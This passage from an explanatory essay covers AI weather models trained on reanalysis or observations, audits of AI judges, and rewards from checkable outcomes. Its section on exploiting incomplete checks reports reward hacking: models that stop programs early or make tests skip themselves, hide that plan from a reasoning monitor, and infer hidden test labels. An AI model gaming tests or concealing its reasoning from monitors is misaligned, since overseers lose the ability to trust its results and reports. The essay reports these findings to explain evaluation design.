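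AIFS-TC does not yet use satellite images or ocean heat, which could help with the hardest storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that ECMWF and its partners have started work on a real-time version and on stress tests with specialist forecasters.

A correction also inherits the errors of whatever data is used as the truth. In *How to systematically develop an effective AI-based bias correction model?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to correct ECMWF temperature forecasts towards ERA5. It reduced a cold bias in East Asia and the Americas from 2.3 °C to 0.7 °C, but a warm bias in Africa only from 2.5 °C to 1.7 °C. These biases are measured against ERA5, so on the mornings when late station reports made ERA5 too warm over Ethiopia, a forecast that moved closer to ERA5 would have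 become less accurate.

### How many labels, and where to collect them

The number of trusted labels needed depends mainly on how small a blind spot developers want to find. A few hundred may be enough to estimate an average over all inputs, and quadrupling the number roughly halves the margin of error. Rare blind spots take many more. If a blind spot covers one input in 500, a random audit of 200 inputs has a 67% chance of missing it. An audit needs about 1,500 inputs for a 95% chance of including even one example, and a single disagreement between the teacher and a trusted label could be a random slip. To include 15 examples on average, the audit would need 7,500 inputs.

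An audit needs far fewer checks if developers can guess where the judge's blind spot is and target it. Suppose they suspect a kind of question that makes up 2% of the total. A random audit of 200 answers would include about four of these, so they could estimate the judge's bias on them only to within roughly 38 points. If they use 100 of the 200 checks on the suspect questions, the margin falls to about 8 points, assuming disagreements vary as much as in the earlier example.

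They can still estimate the overall approval rate by weighting the two groups by their real shares, but the margin of error grows from 5.4 to about 7.5 points. If the guess is wrong, they have lost half of their random audit for nothing. Keeping some checks random therefore makes sense, because only random checks can find a problem nobody suspected.

Knowing how the teacher works can suggest where to look for its errors. For a thermometer in a traditional screen, calm and sunny winter days are an obvious choice. Disagreement between student and teacher can also point to errors, as it did for the late reports from Ethiopia, but only if the student has not copied them.

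There is little evidence that it is easy to choose which labels to check. Wang and colleagues tried targeted checks on a student's rewards, and these did no better than random checks. Dorner and colleagues found that when the evaluated model was at least as good as the AI judge, dividing questions into groups rarely let the judge's verdicts replace more than half of the trusted labels.

### Expert checks of AI overseers

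The trusted labels for an AI overseer usually have to come from experts, whose time is scarce. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, notes that such a test can't feasibly be extended to newer models once the original experts are no longer available. Some developers use another model to supply the missing labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 pieces of software, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness, because agreement with those 39 labels is partly agreement between two models.

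The few expert labels can also go into the judge's instructions as examples, but an unbalanced set can bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that judges accepted too often when most of the examples were acceptances. Examples that were mostly rejections did not make them reject too often, although that result rests on only one set of examples per dataset. Balancing the examples removed the bias toward acceptance but did not make individual verdicts reliable, so the paper still recommends checking the judge against human judgments on each new kind of data.

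A correction measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using two rates, how often the judge recognises good answers and how often it recognises bad ones. In the example with 200 checks, the judge approves 96% of the answers that experts approve and 43% of those they reject. These rates depend on the model that wrote the answers. If a new model's mistakes were more persuasive, the judge would approve more than 43% of its bad answers, and the old correction would be too small. Dorner and colleagues likewise conclude that, without further assumptions, developers must estimate the judge's bias again for every model.

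The problem is worse when the student trains on the judge's verdicts. In the earlier example, strong optimisation raised the share of persuasive wrong answers from 1% to 88%. If these are worth 0 and the judge gives them 1.5, the average overrating rises from 0.015 to 1.32. Expert labels collected before training would have revealed almost none of this overrating. The experts therefore need to keep checking the current student's answers, which helps only if the same wrong answers do not persuade them.

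## Training on measurements and outcomes instead of another system's output

Developers can remove the teacher instead of correcting it with trusted labels. They can train the student directly on measurements, or reward it for results that a computer can check. This stops the student from copying the teacher's systematic errors, but measurements and checks also have gaps.

### Adding observations to ERA5

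FuXiWeather2, a Chinese weather model, does both data assimilation and forecasting. Every six hours, one network combines the latest short forecast with satellite, balloon, ship and station data to estimate the state of the atmosphere, and a second network forecasts from that estimate. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, train the two together on a joint loss:

joint loss = average difference from ERA5 + *w* × average difference from observations

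The first average covers every grid cell, and the second covers only cells with an observation. The weight *w* is 0.2 at the surface, where ERA5 has large errors, and falls to 0.02 high in the atmosphere.

Even a weight of 0.2 gives the observations a lot of influence, because the second average covers far fewer cells. The grid has about 1.04 million cells. If 10,000 of them contain a station, each station report has a weight of 0.2/10,000 in the loss, about 20 times the weight of ERA5's value for the same cell. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the station reports where they exist and toward ERA5 elsewhere. The model can also apply what it learns at stations to similar places without stations.

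ERA5 still shapes the model in other ways. It supplies all the labels in the first stage of training and in the last, which teaches the model to forecast further ahead. The researchers also used ERA5 to simulate readings from three kinds of satellite instrument for years in which they lacked real ones.

Xu and colleagues compared FuXiWeather2's estimates of the atmosphere with ERA5's by starting the same forecasting network from each and checking the 12-hour forecasts against observations. Forecasts from FuXiWeather2's estimates had smaller errors at the surface and in roughly the lowest 1.5 km. Up to about 9 km, FuXiWeather2 also agreed better than ERA5 with satellite measurements that neither system had used.

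However, the average bias was similar from either starting point for most variables. The model may have kept some of ERA5's biases, or the observations may differ from grid-cell averages for other reasons. But FuXiWeather2 had a clearly smaller bias in two-metre temperature than two leading physics-based systems.

Google's WeatherNext 3 also learns from both kinds of target. It has a separate output for temperature and humidity near the ground, trained mainly on reports from stations, ships and buoys. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) withheld 5% of the land stations from training to test whether this output works in new places. At withheld airport stations, its short-range temperature forecasts had up to 30% less error than the previous version's, which had no station targets. Some of this gain comes from a finer grid and a larger model.

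### Forecasting without a physics-based model

Microsoft's ObsCast uses no data from a physics-based weather model, either in training or in operation. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built it in two steps, described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*. First, they trained a network to turn station, satellite and radar data into weather maps on a grid of about 5 km. During training, they hid a station's report and the network predicted it from the surrounding data. They then used the finished maps to train a second network, which makes the forecasts, so the second network still learns from another system's output, but that system was trained on measurements.

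The table shows how much smaller the maps' errors were than those of RTMA, an official US analysis that closely fits station reports:

| | Stations used in training | Withheld stations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Specific humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

The withheld stations are the better guide to accuracy elsewhere, since most places have no station.

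ObsCast forecasts US weather up to 18 hours ahead. Its forecasts were mostly more accurate at weather stations than those of HRRR, the national high-resolution forecast, but HRRR was slightly better for temperature beyond 14 hours. HRRR's advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues scored both systems against ObsCast's own maps. ObsCast's advantage in forecasting rain lasted only four to eight hours.

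ECMWF's GraphDOP forecasts weather for the whole globe and learns only from observations. *GraphDOP* (2024) reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead. Boucher's *AI-DOP* reports that an updated version is especially good at the surface, and that higher in the atmosphere its 12-hour forecasts match those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

OCELOT, a US government prototype, is less accurate than the national physics-based forecast. Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, report a typical temperature error of 3.6 °C after 12 hours, compared with over 6 °C for repeating the last observed temperature. That baseline is easy to beat because 12 hours often separate day from night. Gong, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *DAWP*, forecast satellite readings instead of weather variables, and their forecasts for one instrument beat a similar baseline for about 64 hours.

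| | Training targets | Coverage | Range | Compared with physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and observations | Global | 10 days | Better on most measures |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analyses and observations | Global | 15 days | Better on most measures |
| ObsCast | Station reports and maps learned from them | Land in the US and Europe | 18 hours | Mostly better near the ground |
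| GraphDOP | Observations | Global | 5 days | Equal at 12 hours above the surface |
| OCELOT | Observations | Global | 12 hours | Worse |

The tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but the two systems with the longest range both keep reanalysis among their targets.

### What measurements leave out

Measurements can't serve as training targets in places where nobody takes them. WeatherNext 3's station-trained output at first had strong biases in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues therefore added 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations and filled them with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational system. This greatly reduced the biases without making forecasts worse at withheld stations. But in regions with few stations, the model now learns mostly from a physics-based system again, and an error in that system would be hard to detect there.

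*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) notes that GraphDOP can make predictions for places and times without observations. Nobody can check those predictions directly. A regional system needs information from outside its region. ObsCast's errors grew along the northern edge of the United States, probably because it had too little information about weather arriving from Canada.

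Some variables have few direct measurements. ECMWF's *An update on AI-DOP* points out that most weather satellite observations do not directly measure temperature, humidity or wind. Satellites record radiation, and turning that into a temperature requires a physical or learned model. For rain, WeatherNext 3 trains on two satellite-based products, one of which is the output of another AI model. The forecasts trained on the other product, NASA's IMERG, agreed best with IMERG but were less accurate against US radar. Models trained on ERA5 show the same pattern.

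Instruments have systematic errors too. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists poor siting and sensor drift among the causes. A model trained on station reports can learn any such error it can predict from its inputs, such as the falsely warm readings from traditional thermometer screens on calm, sunny winter days. A test against withheld stations with the same type of screen would score the falsely warm predictions as correct, because those stations' readings have the same error.

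### Why reanalysis remains attractive

HealDA, from Nvidia, turns 24 hours of observations into an estimate of the global atmosphere, but it still learns from ERA5. For each moment, ERA5 supplies values for 74 variables at 49,152 points, or about 3.6 million labels with no gaps. Existing forecasting models can also use HealDA's estimates directly. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) started three such models from these estimates without retraining them. The forecasts lost less than a day of useful range compared with forecasts started from ERA5.

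The quality of ERA5 largely limits how good HealDA can become, as its developers acknowledge, and HealDA has not reached that limit. Its estimates of air pressure patterns about 5.5 km up differed from ERA5 by roughly twice as much as ECMWF's operational analysis did. HealDA's errors in large-scale weather patterns were much smaller in the training years than in the test year, a sign that it had partly memorised its training data, which covered twenty years, or only about 7,300 days.

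Training only on observations can make this shortage worse. OCELOT learned from nine years of observations, while FuXiWeather2's forecasting network first trained on 37 years of ERA5.

The available instruments also change. When data from some satellite sensors were missing for weeks in 2022, HealDA's errors rose by 5 to 10% for most variables and fluctuated more for air pressure patterns. Conventional data assimilation is less vulnerable because its background forecast carries information forward from earlier observations.

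Relying on ERA5 also creates a practical problem, because even its preliminary version appears about five days late and real forecasts must start from another analysis. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* that starting from another analysis generally made ERA5-trained models less accurate, at least when scored against ERA5. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the starting state until the model's short forecast fitted real observations.

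Observations can also correct ERA5's errors after a model has been trained. Huang and colleagues trained a model to generate realistic weather maps from ERA5, then steered its output towards station reports. At withheld US stations, its error was 35.7% smaller than ERA5's. A conventional method that corrected ERA5 directly with the same reports reduced the error by 33.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the reports rather than the method.

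ECMWF is developing analysis-based and observation-based forecasting in parallel. A diagram of its plans in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) shows the observation-based system producing forecasts and a reanalysis, the latter marked with a question mark.

### Rewards from checkable outcomes

In AI training, the closest equivalent to a measurement is an outcome that a computer can check. A program can compare an answer with the known solution, run code against tests or verify each step of a formal proof. The reward then doesn't depend on whether an overseer finds the answer persuasive.

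In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model this way on mathematics, code and similar problems. Its accuracy on a difficult US school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70% without any worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because the model being trained can exploit their errors.

Proof checkers can make some labelling errors harmless. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on millions of problems that another model had translated into a formal language. A mistranslation produces a different problem, but the checker can still verify a proof of it, so the reward remains correct. The translation does need to be accurate when the goal is to solve the original problem, and people translated the 2024 International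 Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand.

A student can become more accurate even when its rewards are unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model with either correct or random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones. Random rewards did not help other model families in the same way. Training apparently strengthened useful habits Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code.

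### How models exploit incomplete checks

A program that tricks the tests earns the same reward as a correct one. As with the errors that a judge overlooks, equal rewards leave the ratio of the two unchanged, so tricks stay rare if the starting model usually finds correct programs more often. But if 0.1% of the starting model's programs for a hard task are correct and 1% are tricks, tricks can make up 91% of its programs after training. Incomplete tests are therefore most dangerous on tasks that the student can rarely solve properly.

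*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned two such tricks during training: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the tests skip themselves. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when the researchers made the second model's verdict part of the reward and trained against it heavily, the first model learned to cheat without revealing its plan in its reasoning.

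How much of the check the student can see also seems to matter. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on a set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the full scoring code.

Correct labels do not prevent this problem. Some of the automated researchers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment worked out hidden test labels from their own scores. Developers can limit scoring attempts and keep some tests hidden, but each measure blocks only some tricks. Someone must also decide whether an unexpected solution is a good idea or a trick.

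### Judgments without a timely outcome

Outcomes can be better labels than a judge's estimates, even though a single outcome is very noisy. Suppose a kind of event happens 70% of the time, but a judge always puts the probability at 80%. The judge's squared error is 0.01. The average of *N* independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/*N*, which is smaller once *N* exceeds 21.

Many judgments have no such outcome. No test can settle whether a summary is fair, a story is moving or a refusal was too cautious. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Other outcomes come too late. If a medical recommendation takes ten years to prove right or wrong, developers will probably have replaced the model by then. They also see only what happened after the chosen treatment, not what would have happened after a different one. And if a plan might cause a disaster, someone has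 to judge it before anyone carries it out.

When outcomes take a long time to become known, developers can use an earlier signal, such as user satisfaction, but that is a proxy label with its own systematic errors. They still need an overseer for these tasks. They can check the overseer's past judgments against outcomes that have since become known, though cases that resolve quickly may be easier to judge than slower ones.
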